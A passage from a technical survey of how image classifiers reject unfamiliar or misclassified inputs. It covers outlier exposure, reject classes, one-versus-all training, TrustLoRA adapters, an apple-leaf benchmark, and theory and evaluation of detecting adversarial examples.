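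One experiment compared two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix. The CutMix classifier was slightly more accurate and better at detecting MNIST digits, but its ID errors were harder to detect. These separate measures don't show which classifier is better overall, but the ordinarily trained one scored higher on DS-F1.

Two thresholds can never have a lower DS-F1 than a single threshold, because either of the two can be set to accept everything. This guarantee depends on choosing the thresholds with the test labels, so a deployed system might not have the same advantage. Separate thresholds can also wrongly accept an input that is moderately suspicious on both scores, like input D in the earlier example of the optimal rule.

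Li and colleagues found that combining an OOD score with softmax confidence helped a lot when the OOD images were very different from the ID data, but only a little when they were similar. This matches the lack of improvement on Near-ImageNet-200 four years earlier. Changing how the scores are combined helps little if the OOD score contains no information about the new classes.

### Unknown OOD shares and correct answers on shifted inputs

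The plug-in rule contains the OOD share $\pi$, and the experiments used its true value. Narasimhan and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to it and suggest estimating it from past records. The estimate can become outdated, for example after a camera fault or when a new group of users arrives. SIRC has no term for the OOD share, so its ranking stays the same when that share or the costs change. Designers can only move the threshold or choose another score.

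Neither method allows for a correct answer on an OOD input. Xia and Bouganis define OOD inputs as those from classes the classifier doesn't know, so every accepted one is an error. Narasimhan and colleagues kept their fixed penalty for accepting OOD inputs even in a test where those inputs were corrupted copies of CIFAR-100 images. The plug-in rule trained with a mixture of ID images and web images had an average cost of 0.185 there, compared with 0.359 for softmax and 0.355 for SIRC with the residual. The penalty applies even when the classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, so a detector can get a low cost by discarding many right answers. The published figures do not include the classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images.

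The same problem affects input G in the SIRC example. G might be a photograph from a new class, or a cartoon of a dog that the classifier correctly labels with 95% confidence. SIRC multiplies the doubt by 8.39 in both cases. Even if tests showed that the classifier was right on nearly all such cartoons, the formula would stay the same, because its constants come only from ID data.

Labelled examples of shifted inputs can supply it. Xia and Bouganis mention work by Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) on question answering, in which the detector is a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, trained on ID and covariate-shifted examples after the classifier is finished. Heng and Soh's density ratio also accounts for shifted inputs that the classifier gets right. Engineers who already use SIRC's two scores could more simply fit a small model that predicts from them whether the classifier's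 answer is right, using labelled inputs of every kind they expect. If the classifier answers most unfamiliar inputs in that sample correctly, the model will give unfamiliarity little weight.

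## Training the classifier and the rejection rule together

Engineers who can retrain a classifier don't need to add a separate detector. They can change the training loss so that a single network learns both to classify inputs and to signal when it should not answer. Training can then change the features, which no combination of post-hoc scores can do. Whether the network rejects the right inputs depends on what the added loss term penalises. In most published designs, that term separates training images from outliers and does not depend on whether the classifier's answer is correct.

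### Flat outputs on sample outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. They fine-tune a trained classifier on its usual labelled images together with a large collection of outliers. With $p(i \mid x)$ for the softmax probability of class $i$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(i\mid x)\Big]$$

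The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, an outlier that receives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 3.08 to the second average, while one that receives a probability of 1/3 for each class contributes 1.10. After training, the system rejects images with a low maximum softmax probability, as before.

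For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training outliers were small pictures from the web, and the OOD test images came from other datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the share of ID images a system has to reject to catch 95% of the OOD images. Outlier exposure reduced this share from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise and so became no better at detecting anything else.

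The second term depends only on which collection an image came from, so it does not directly train the network to lower its confidence when it misclassifies an ID image. Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *TrustLoRA*, measured the effect of outlier exposure on digitally corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting new classes from 0.69 to 0.85. But on the corrupted images, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.85 to 0.83, and accuracy fell from 66.1% to 62.2%. On CIFAR-10, error detection hardly changed and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

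Li and colleagues, in their critique of OOD detection methods, also found that outlier exposure made a CIFAR-10 classifier less accurate under covariate shift. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible, but a classifier can remain accurate on ordinary test images and still become less accurate on altered ones. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) says that outlier exposure often lowers test accuracy. In its experiments, soft labels, which leave some probability for the other classes, prevented this drop.

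### High confidence far from the data

No collection of outliers can include everything a system might receive. One early method, the "confident classifier", generated artificial outliers just outside the training data, in the hope that low confidence there would extend to everything farther away. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why confidence often doesn't stay low farther from the data.

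Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Suppose we start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Eventually $\alpha x$ enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit of class $k$ is

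$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^{\top} x + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the gap between the logit with the largest slope $v_k^{\top}x$ and the others then grows, and the confidence approaches 1. With two classes and a logit gap of $0.2\alpha$, confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$. Only a tie for the largest slope would prevent this, and nothing in the training makes a tie likely. Low confidence near the data therefore does not ensure low confidence farther away.

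Vernekar and colleagues showed this with points on a plane. The known classes were two round clusters centred 20 units apart, and the training outliers lay close around them. The first network learned to assign low confidence to those outliers but assigned high confidence to many points farther away. A second network, with an extra "reject" class for the outliers, rejected the distant points. Both designs worked when the training outliers came from the whole test area.

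The argument about infinity doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits. Confidence can still become high within those limits if one logit grows large enough, as it did in the experiment, but that experiment had only two dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues don't prove that a reject class will always be the predicted class far from the data. The reject class helps only if its logit has the largest slope in every outer region, which depends on how well the training outliers surround the known classes. Even in two dimensions, the generator they tested failed to produce outliers on every side.

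### Extra outputs for rejection

A network with $K$ known classes and a reject class has $K+1$ outputs. For an outlier, the loss is $-\log p(K+1 \mid x)$, so training raises the probability of the reject class instead of making the known classes' probabilities more uniform. *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses several reject outputs so that the network can assign different kinds of outlier to different outputs.

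They first train the classifier in the usual way. Then they continue with batches that mix labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers, using the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid x_{\mathrm{ID}}) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t \mid x_{\mathrm{out}})$$

with $\lambda = 5$. The target $t$ is always one of the reject outputs. If the network already gives an outlier to a reject output, that output becomes the target. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a reject output at random. In use, the system adds up the probabilities of all the reject outputs and rejects the image if the total is too high.

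With five reject outputs for CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.977, compared with 0.959 for outlier exposure. With ten reject outputs for CIFAR-100, it was 0.882, compared with 0.814. The gain almost disappeared when the new classes resembled the known ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, both methods had an AUROC of about 0.78.

Hendrycks and colleagues had found a reject class less competitive than flat outputs, so a reject class is not always better. The choice of outliers seems to matter at least as much as the design. Mohseni and colleagues took their outliers from Tiny Images, the web collection that the CIFAR images also came from. When they used ImageNet photographs instead, the AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.904 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.882 to 0.850 for CIFAR-100. Blending some in-distribution images into the new outliers recovered only about 0.01 in each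 case.

Mohseni and colleagues also measured how their detector affected ordinary classification errors, which is unusual in work on OOD detection. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the error rate on accepted CIFAR-100 images fell by 11.8 points from 23.7%, but the detector rejected about 40% of the ID images to achieve this. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the classifier had mislabeled 42% of the rejected ID images, so more than half of those rejections discarded a correct answer. Random rejection would have given 24%, so the reject outputs carried some information about likely errors even though they weren't trained to detect them. The experiment doesn't show whether they detect such errors better than softmax confidence does.

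### One binary classifier per class

Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, need no outliers at all. They train one binary classifier for each known class, and every image from another known class serves as a negative example. An input from a new class should then get a "no" from all of them. If $g_i(x)$ is the logit of classifier $i$ and $\sigma$ is the function that turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, the one-versus-all loss is

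$$L_{\mathrm{OVA}} = -\log \sigma\big(g_y(x)\big) - \sum_{i\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_i(x))\big)$$

A rule for combining evidence then turns the $K$ separate probabilities into $K+1$ that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{1+\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}, \qquad p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}$$

This is softmax with an extra class whose logit is always zero. The table applies the formulas to three invented inputs.

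| Logits | Ordinary softmax confidence | Largest $p_i$ | $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, −4 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2, 2, −4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The system rejects an input as OOD if $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is at least as large as every class probability, as it is for the last input. Otherwise, it rejects the input as a likely error if the largest $p_i$ is below a threshold, which would reject the middle input. Ordinary softmax would be more confident about the last input than the middle one.

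Since $\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}$ equals $e^{-E(x)}$, where $E$ is the energy at temperature 1, $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. The difference is in training, where the one-versus-all loss, unlike the ordinary loss, fixes the overall level of the logits because each binary classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction.

Training only binary classifiers can make the network less accurate when there are many classes. Cheng and colleagues therefore minimise $\beta L_{\mathrm{OVA}} - (1-\beta)\log p_y(x)$, with $\beta = 0.95$ for the CIFAR datasets. They also compute each class's logit from the distance between an image's features and a learned centre for that class, and add a small penalty that draws the features of training images towards their class centres.

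With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this network beat softmax on an ordinary classifier both at detecting new inputs (an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.916) and at finding its own errors (0.940 against 0.934). On CIFAR-100 it was better at detecting new inputs (0.815 against 0.766) but worse at finding errors (0.854 against 0.878). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a single centre may be too simple a description of a CIFAR-100 class. CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.6%, though about one point of this may come from using a smaller batch size than for the ordinary classifier.

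The method also worked without retraining the whole network. Cheng and colleagues froze a pretrained transformer and trained only new class centres for 500 ImageNet classes. Replacing an ordinary last layer with these centres raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.1% and the AUROC for texture images from 0.864 to 0.907, and fewer of the accepted answers were wrong. Without the multi-class term in the loss, the one-versus-all version was slightly better at detecting textures but much worse at rejecting inputs it misclassified.

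### Two adapters for two kinds of shift

Zhu and Zhang aim at the same target as Averly and Chao's labels, which is to accept the right answers and reject everything else. Their method, TrustLoRA, keeps the pretrained network and adds *low-rank adapters*, small sets of weights that modify its layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ multiplies it by

$$W + BA$$

instead. $W$ stays frozen, $A$ is a fixed random matrix with only four rows, and training changes only $B$. If $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers, but $B$ contains just 2,048. For a ResNet-18 with 10.9 million weights, the adapters have about 0.25 million.

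Zhu and Zhang train two adapters separately, for ten passes through the data:

- The adapter for covariate shift learns from labelled ID images and two distorted copies of each, which the AugMix procedure produces. Its loss is $-\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}$. The term JS measures how much the network's predictions for the three versions differ from their average, so training makes the predictions agree.
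- The adapter for new classes learns from the same ID images and a collection of random outlier images. Its loss is that of outlier exposure in a slightly different form, $-\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{out}})\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\big)$, where KL measures how far the prediction for an outlier is from the flat distribution $\mathcal{U}$.

They then add a weighted average of the two to the frozen network:

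$$\tau = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\mathrm{cov}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\mathrm{sem}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, both adapters count equally. The merged network classifies the input, and its maximum softmax probability decides whether to reject.

The main tests mixed corrupted CIFAR images with images from six other datasets. They used 15 kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, with about as many misclassified corrupted images as new-class images. To measure overall performance, Zhu and Zhang rejected images in order of increasing confidence, recorded the error rate among the remaining images at each stage, and averaged these rates. An accepted image from a new class always counted as an error. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 at the mildest severity.

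| Training data and method | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, right against wrong answers | AUROC, new classes | Average error rate when accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.9% | 0.886 | 0.862 | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, covariate adapter | 90.5% | 0.905 | 0.879 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, new-class adapter | 87.4% | 0.899 | 0.961 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 90.8% | 0.914 | 0.937 | 2.9% |
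| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 66.1% | 0.847 | 0.694 | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100, covariate adapter | 70.5% | 0.845 | 0.754 | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, new-class adapter | 64.0% | 0.837 | 0.824 | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 70.3% | 0.840 | 0.835 | 13.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the merged network improved in every column and made about half as many errors among the answers it accepted. On CIFAR-100, the average error rate also fell because the network made fewer mistakes and detected more of the new classes. However, it became slightly worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on corrupted images.

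The covariate adapter accounts for much of the gain. At the strongest corruption, it alone lowered the average error rate on CIFAR-100 from 27.9% to 17.8%, and adding the other adapter lowered it only to 17.2%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with artificial frost, the covariate adapter lowered the rate from 18.8% to 16.7%, and both together lowered it to 16.0%. A team worried mainly about changes in appearance could therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary training with distorted images, without collecting any outliers.

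When Zhu and Zhang replaced TrustLoRA's new-class adapter with SIRC, a post-hoc score, and kept the covariate adapter, the average error rate on CIFAR-100 at the mildest severity rose from 13.0% to 14.0%. A CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch with *OpenMix*, which uses outliers to help find the classifier's own errors, had the same rate as TrustLoRA after rounding at the mildest severity, 2.9%, but a higher rate at the strongest, 6.7% against 5.7%.

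Zhu and Zhang argue that separate adapters work better than training one network on both losses at once, because one loss draws shifted images towards their classes while the other pushes outliers away, and the two kinds of image often overlap. The results only partly support this. On CIFAR-100, full training on both losses gave a rate of 13.9% at the mildest severity, against 13.0% for the adapter method, TrustLoRA. At the next level, the rates were 14.3% for full training and 14.9% for TrustLoRA. At both levels, TrustLoRA had the better AUROC for separating right answers from everything else.

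Their clearer advantage is that designers can change $\alpha$ to favour one kind of rejection without retraining, or remove the adapters and recover the original network exactly. Any such change also alters the classifier's answers, so designers need to test accuracy and set a new threshold each time. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the merged network was slightly worse at detecting its own errors, and Zhu and Zhang added a third adapter to correct this.

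All the shifts in these tests are digital corruptions of familiar photographs. The method has not yet shown the same gains on images from a new camera or hospital.

### Apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared several of these designs on photographs of apple leaves. A ResNet-18 classified each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases, and was supposed to reject photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights all five classes equally, and the AUROC for each OOD set.

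| Method | Outliers in training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score, no retraining | no | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Binary classifier per class | no | 0.942 | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
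| Explicit OOD class | yes | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| WOODS | mixed, unlabelled | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 |

Energy fine-tuning adds the following penalty to the classification loss:

$$\max\big(0, E(x_{\mathrm{ID}})-m_{\mathrm{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0, m_{\mathrm{out}}-E(x_{\mathrm{out}})\big)^2$$

Energy-based fine-tuning pushes the energy of leaves below $m_{\mathrm{in}}$ and the energy of outliers above $m_{\mathrm{out}}$. WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers. It is trained to label as much of the mixture OOD as possible while limiting how many known leaves it rejects and how much the classification loss rises.

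Shah names energy fine-tuning as the best practical method and treats the explicit OOD class as an upper bound, arguing that designers rarely have labelled OOD data. But energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure used the same ImageNet-O images as the explicit OOD class, also marked as outliers, so it is fairer to conclude that the explicit OOD class did best in this test.

The test was easy for the network, which could solve it by separating close-ups of leaves from pictures of everything else. The OOD images included no leaves from other crops and no apple diseases outside the five classes, though a grower is more likely to photograph these than a car. Shah also did not measure how well any method detects the classifier's own errors. The classifier's balanced accuracy of 0.934 means that, averaged across classes, it mislabels 6.6% of leaves.

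A post-hoc score might have achieved much of the improvement without retraining. On the original classifier, the distance to the nearest training features separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, close to the 0.826 for outlier exposure. After energy fine-tuning, the AUROC for the same distance rose to 0.98, so training had also improved the features. The softmax figures are less certain because the paper gives both 0.415 and 0.58 for flowers.

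Several methods were also hard to train. With a high learning rate and a large weight on the outliers, outlier exposure made the network give nearly flat outputs for leaves as well as for outliers. Training from scratch with outliers did not converge stably on about 10,000 images. In one early run of WOODS, the weight on the OOD penalty grew without limit and validation accuracy fell by 20%, until Shah capped the weight.

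### A loss that depends on correctness

Joint training removes the mismatch only if rejecting an error lowers the loss and rejecting a correct answer raises it. The simplest such loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $c$ for a rejection, averaged over labelled inputs of every kind the system will face. This average is lowest when the system rejects exactly the inputs whose probability of error is above $c$, which is the extended rule for minimising expected loss. Engineers would need a smooth approximation for training, because this loss changes in jumps.

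Outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and reject classes still use the wrong target, because they train the network to reject members of an outlier collection instead of inputs it would misclassify. These targets agree only when the outliers belong to new classes. If the collection includes images of known classes in an unfamiliar style, the network learns to reject them even when it could classify them correctly.

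The ordinary classification loss depends on correctness because it heavily penalizes confident wrong answers on training images. This is one reason softmax confidence is fairly good at finding errors, and why adding an outlier term can make it worse at this. Zhu and Zhang point out that separating known from unknown classes can make the confidence of right and wrong answers on shifted images more similar. Their method reduces this conflict but still trains on outlier labels, and they consider correctness mainly in evaluation.

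Training the rejection rule directly on the classifier's errors is hard in practice because a network makes very few errors on its training images. Engineers would need labelled images that the network has not trained on, including shifted ones, and would have to recheck its answers as training changes them.

### When retraining is worth it

Joint training has the fewest drawbacks for a team that is already about to retrain and has a good source of outliers. Using adapters or a new last layer reduces the computation but not the work of testing the result. The choice of outliers can change detection by several points, as it did for Mohseni and colleagues. Accuracy on altered images needs its own test, because outlier exposure can lower it while ordinary accuracy barely changes.

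A team cannot use any of these designs if it cannot change the classifier's weights, for example because it can reach the classifier only through a supplier's interface or because a regulator has approved the classifier in its present form. The team can still train a separate error predictor, like the small model suggested for SIRC's two scores. This predictor cannot improve the classifier's features, but it can be trained on the correct target, whereas a jointly trained OOD detector usually is not.

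## Detection when inputs are deliberately altered

The expected-cost rule assumes that inputs arrive by chance, so a small labelled sample can show how often the classifier fails on unfamiliar ones. That average error rate is a poor guide when an attacker chooses the input to defeat the system, because the attacker needs only one that works. The usual case is an *adversarial example*, an image that the attacker has changed so slightly that people still see the same object but the classifier gives a different answer.

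The system gives a wrong answer only if the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the same image. Researchers often test the two parts separately, by altering images to fool the classifier and then counting how many the detector rejects. Suppose they fool the classifier on all of 100 photographs, and the detector rejects 90 of the altered versions. The system appears to fail on only 10, but for 60 of the other 90 photographs, there may be a different alteration that fools the classifier and passes the detector. An attacker who looks for such alterations would then defeat the system on 70 photographs. Guérin and colleagues could not have found this problem with their simulated perfect detector, because by construction no alteration could get past it.

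### Robust error with and without rejection

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines error for a classifier alone and for a classifier with a detector. Let $x$ be an ordinary image with the correct label $y$, $d$ a measure of distance between images, and $\epsilon$ the largest change the attacker may make. The *robust error* of a classifier $f$ that always answers is

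$$R_{\epsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat x)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as an error if at least one allowed alteration makes the classifier wrong.

Now let $g$ be the classifier and detector together. Its output is either a label or $\bot$, which means "reject". The *robust error with detection* is

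$$R^{\mathrm{det}}_{\epsilon}(g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The system succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Rejecting the original counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

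### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proves that anyone who has a detector with a given robust error at distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that always answers and has at most the same robust error at distance $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier handles a possibly altered image $\hat x$ as follows:

1. It runs the detector system $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ gives a label, the classifier gives the same label.
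2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and gives the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it picks a label at random.

To see why this works, take an original image $x$ on which $g$ succeeds at distance $\epsilon$, and an altered version $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

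$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

so $g$ must also label $x'$ correctly. The new classifier is therefore right on every altered version within $\epsilon/2$.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

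The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a system can reject any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. This system's robust error with detection at $\epsilon$ is no higher than the classifier's robust error at $\epsilon/2$. Unlike the first construction, this one can lose correct answers on unaltered images, because it may reject images that the classifier labels correctly.

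### Checking published claims

The theorem lets researchers compare a detector with the best known robust classifiers, which they have tested more thoroughly. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If this is true, there must also be a classifier with 90% robust accuracy for changes of up to 4. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% for changes of that size.

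Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied that a classifier far more robust than any then known existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. For one of the 12, the detector by Lee and colleagues, who introduced the Mahalanobis score, the results implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 10, compared with 59% for the best classifier known at the time.

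Tramèr thinks these figures arose mainly because most of the papers tested detectors on a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to fool the detector. Some did use attacks aimed at the detector, but these were probably too weak. One paper allowed changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could then replace one digit with another, so no detector could achieve the claimed result.

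For certified systems, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, the published results closely match the theorem. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4, and a certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8. When these limits were doubled to 8 and 16, the figures were 33% and 32%.

A detector is therefore not an easy fix for a classifier's weakness, but it can help a little. In the certified results for changes of up to 8, the classifier was provably right on 33% of images, while the system with a detector was provably safe on 37%.

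### What the theorem leaves open

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because it would have to search up to about $10^{2931}$ images if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by as much as 4. The theorem does not cover efficient classifiers, so a fast, robust detector could still exist for a task on which every robust classifier is slow. Judging from the available evidence, Tramèr doubts that extra computation would help much in practice, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to be limited by the amount of training data. A detector that fails his test may therefore be a real breakthrough, but its makers should expect the same scrutiny as for a breakthrough in classification.

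The proof also depends on the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are stickers or other marks that cover part of an image, and the usual measure of their size does not satisfy this inequality. The definitions also do not cover images from new classes, which have no correct label for the system to give.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the theorem applies to systems that judge each input without access to the rest of the test set. Earlier work had proved that, for some problems, a system that can both reject inputs and use the unlabelled test inputs gets guarantees that are otherwise impossible. The method from that earlier work performed poorly on deep networks under strong attacks, and Palumbo and colleagues report better robust accuracy with their own.

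More recent theory takes limits on computation into account. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, define a defence as a classifier together with a rule that flags inputs. The attacker sends a batch of any inputs, with no limit on distance. The defence fails only if the classifier gets many of them wrong and the rule flags them about as often as ordinary inputs. They prove that every classification task that is learnable with modest computing resources has at least one of two things:

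- an attack that defeats every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, or
- a defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power than the defender.

"Much less" means below roughly the square root of the stronger side's resources. The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. With one choice of constants, the rule need not react until the defence gets more than 54% of a batch wrong, and even then the flag rates need to differ by only 0.1 percentage points. A difference in flag rates shows only that the batch is unusual, so the system cannot use it to decide which answers to withhold.

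### Rejecting harmless changes

Under Tramèr's definition, a system can reject every altered image without penalty, however small the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that this can reward systems for rejecting images they could have classified correctly. If a car's system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to intervene.

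CCAT, a method tested on classifiers of handwritten digits, is an extreme case. It rejected fewer than 2% of ordinary digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% for changes of up to 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the test digits, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to make it reject the image. An attacker could therefore make the system useless with changes too small to matter, without causing any wrong answers.

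Chen and colleagues therefore divide the permitted changes into small and large ones. For changes up to $\alpha\epsilon$, both a rejection and a wrong answer count as failures. For larger changes, up to $\epsilon$, only a wrong answer counts. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives Tramèr's robust error with detection, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary robust error. They recommend reporting results for several values of $\alpha$, since rejections are more harmful in some applications than in others.

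The CPR method rejects an image if it finds a slightly different version that the classifier labels differently. It is an approximate and much faster form of Tramèr's second construction. Suppose an attacker can change an image by up to 8 units, and every original image is at least 6 units from the nearest image with a different label. Without rejection, some changes between 6 and 8 could fool the classifier. A system that rejects every image within 2 units of a boundary between labels would catch these, because a change of 8 can take an image at most 2 units past the boundary. The system would still answer correctly after any change smaller than 4.

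On the digits, when inputs altered by up to 0.02 also had to be answered correctly, CCAT's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 99.4%, while CPR's rose from 9.6% to 9.7%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, CPR failed on 43% of the images, compared with 50% for the best alternative. With changes of up to 16, CPR failed on 78%. The attacks were designed against each complete system, but a stronger attack could still raise these rates.

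### What robustness means for an OOD detector

Research on OOD detectors uses "adversarial robustness" in more than one sense. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) distinguishes *robust OOD detection* from *unified robustness*. In robust OOD detection, a detector must tell in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs even after someone has altered them to deceive it. Unified robustness means that one approach protects a network against both adversarial examples and OOD inputs. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses "unified robustness" for tests in which the attack targets only the classifier, and studies this case.

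Under an existing definition, a small alteration that preserves an image's meaning does not change whether the image is ID or OOD. A dog photograph from the ID data therefore stays ID after such an attack, and a perfectly robust OOD detector should accept it. If the classifier now labels the photograph as a truck, the system fails even though the detector correctly accepted the image.

Lorenz and colleagues add the condition that the original $x$ and the altered version $x'$ produce different *attention maps*:

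$$A_C(x) \neq A_C(x')$$

An attention map shows which parts of an image contributed most to the answer of the classifier $C$. The new condition depends on the classifier, but not on whether its answer is right or whether the detector accepts the input. It also sets no minimum difference between the maps. In the experiments, the DeepFool attack fooled the classifiers on every image but often left the maps very similar. The condition may help explain how an attack works, but Tramèr's definition is more useful for measuring whether a system is safe.

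They tested 16 post-hoc detectors. Thirteen appeared earlier: maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, ODIN, ReAct, ASH, DICE, SCALE, KNN, ViM, GRAM and two forms of the Mahalanobis score. The others were GEN, KLM and NNGuide. The table gives six detectors' AUROC for separating altered images from ordinary ones. PGD is a standard strong attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

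| Detector | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| ViM | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| KNN | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

An AUROC near 0 means that the detector almost always rates altered images as more familiar than ordinary ones. PGD probably makes the classifier very confident in its wrong answer, and the softmax and energy scores treat high confidence as a sign of familiarity. DeepFool stops close to the point where the answer changes, so the classifier is less confident and these scores do better. The Mahalanobis score separates the PGD images almost perfectly on ImageNet but does no better than chance with DeepFool, so testing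 it only with PGD would give a badly misleading result.

AUROC does not measure how often the system fails, because the classifier still labels some altered images correctly. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the weakest attack, FGSM, fooled the classifier on only 59% of images. More importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who knows about the detector could do better.

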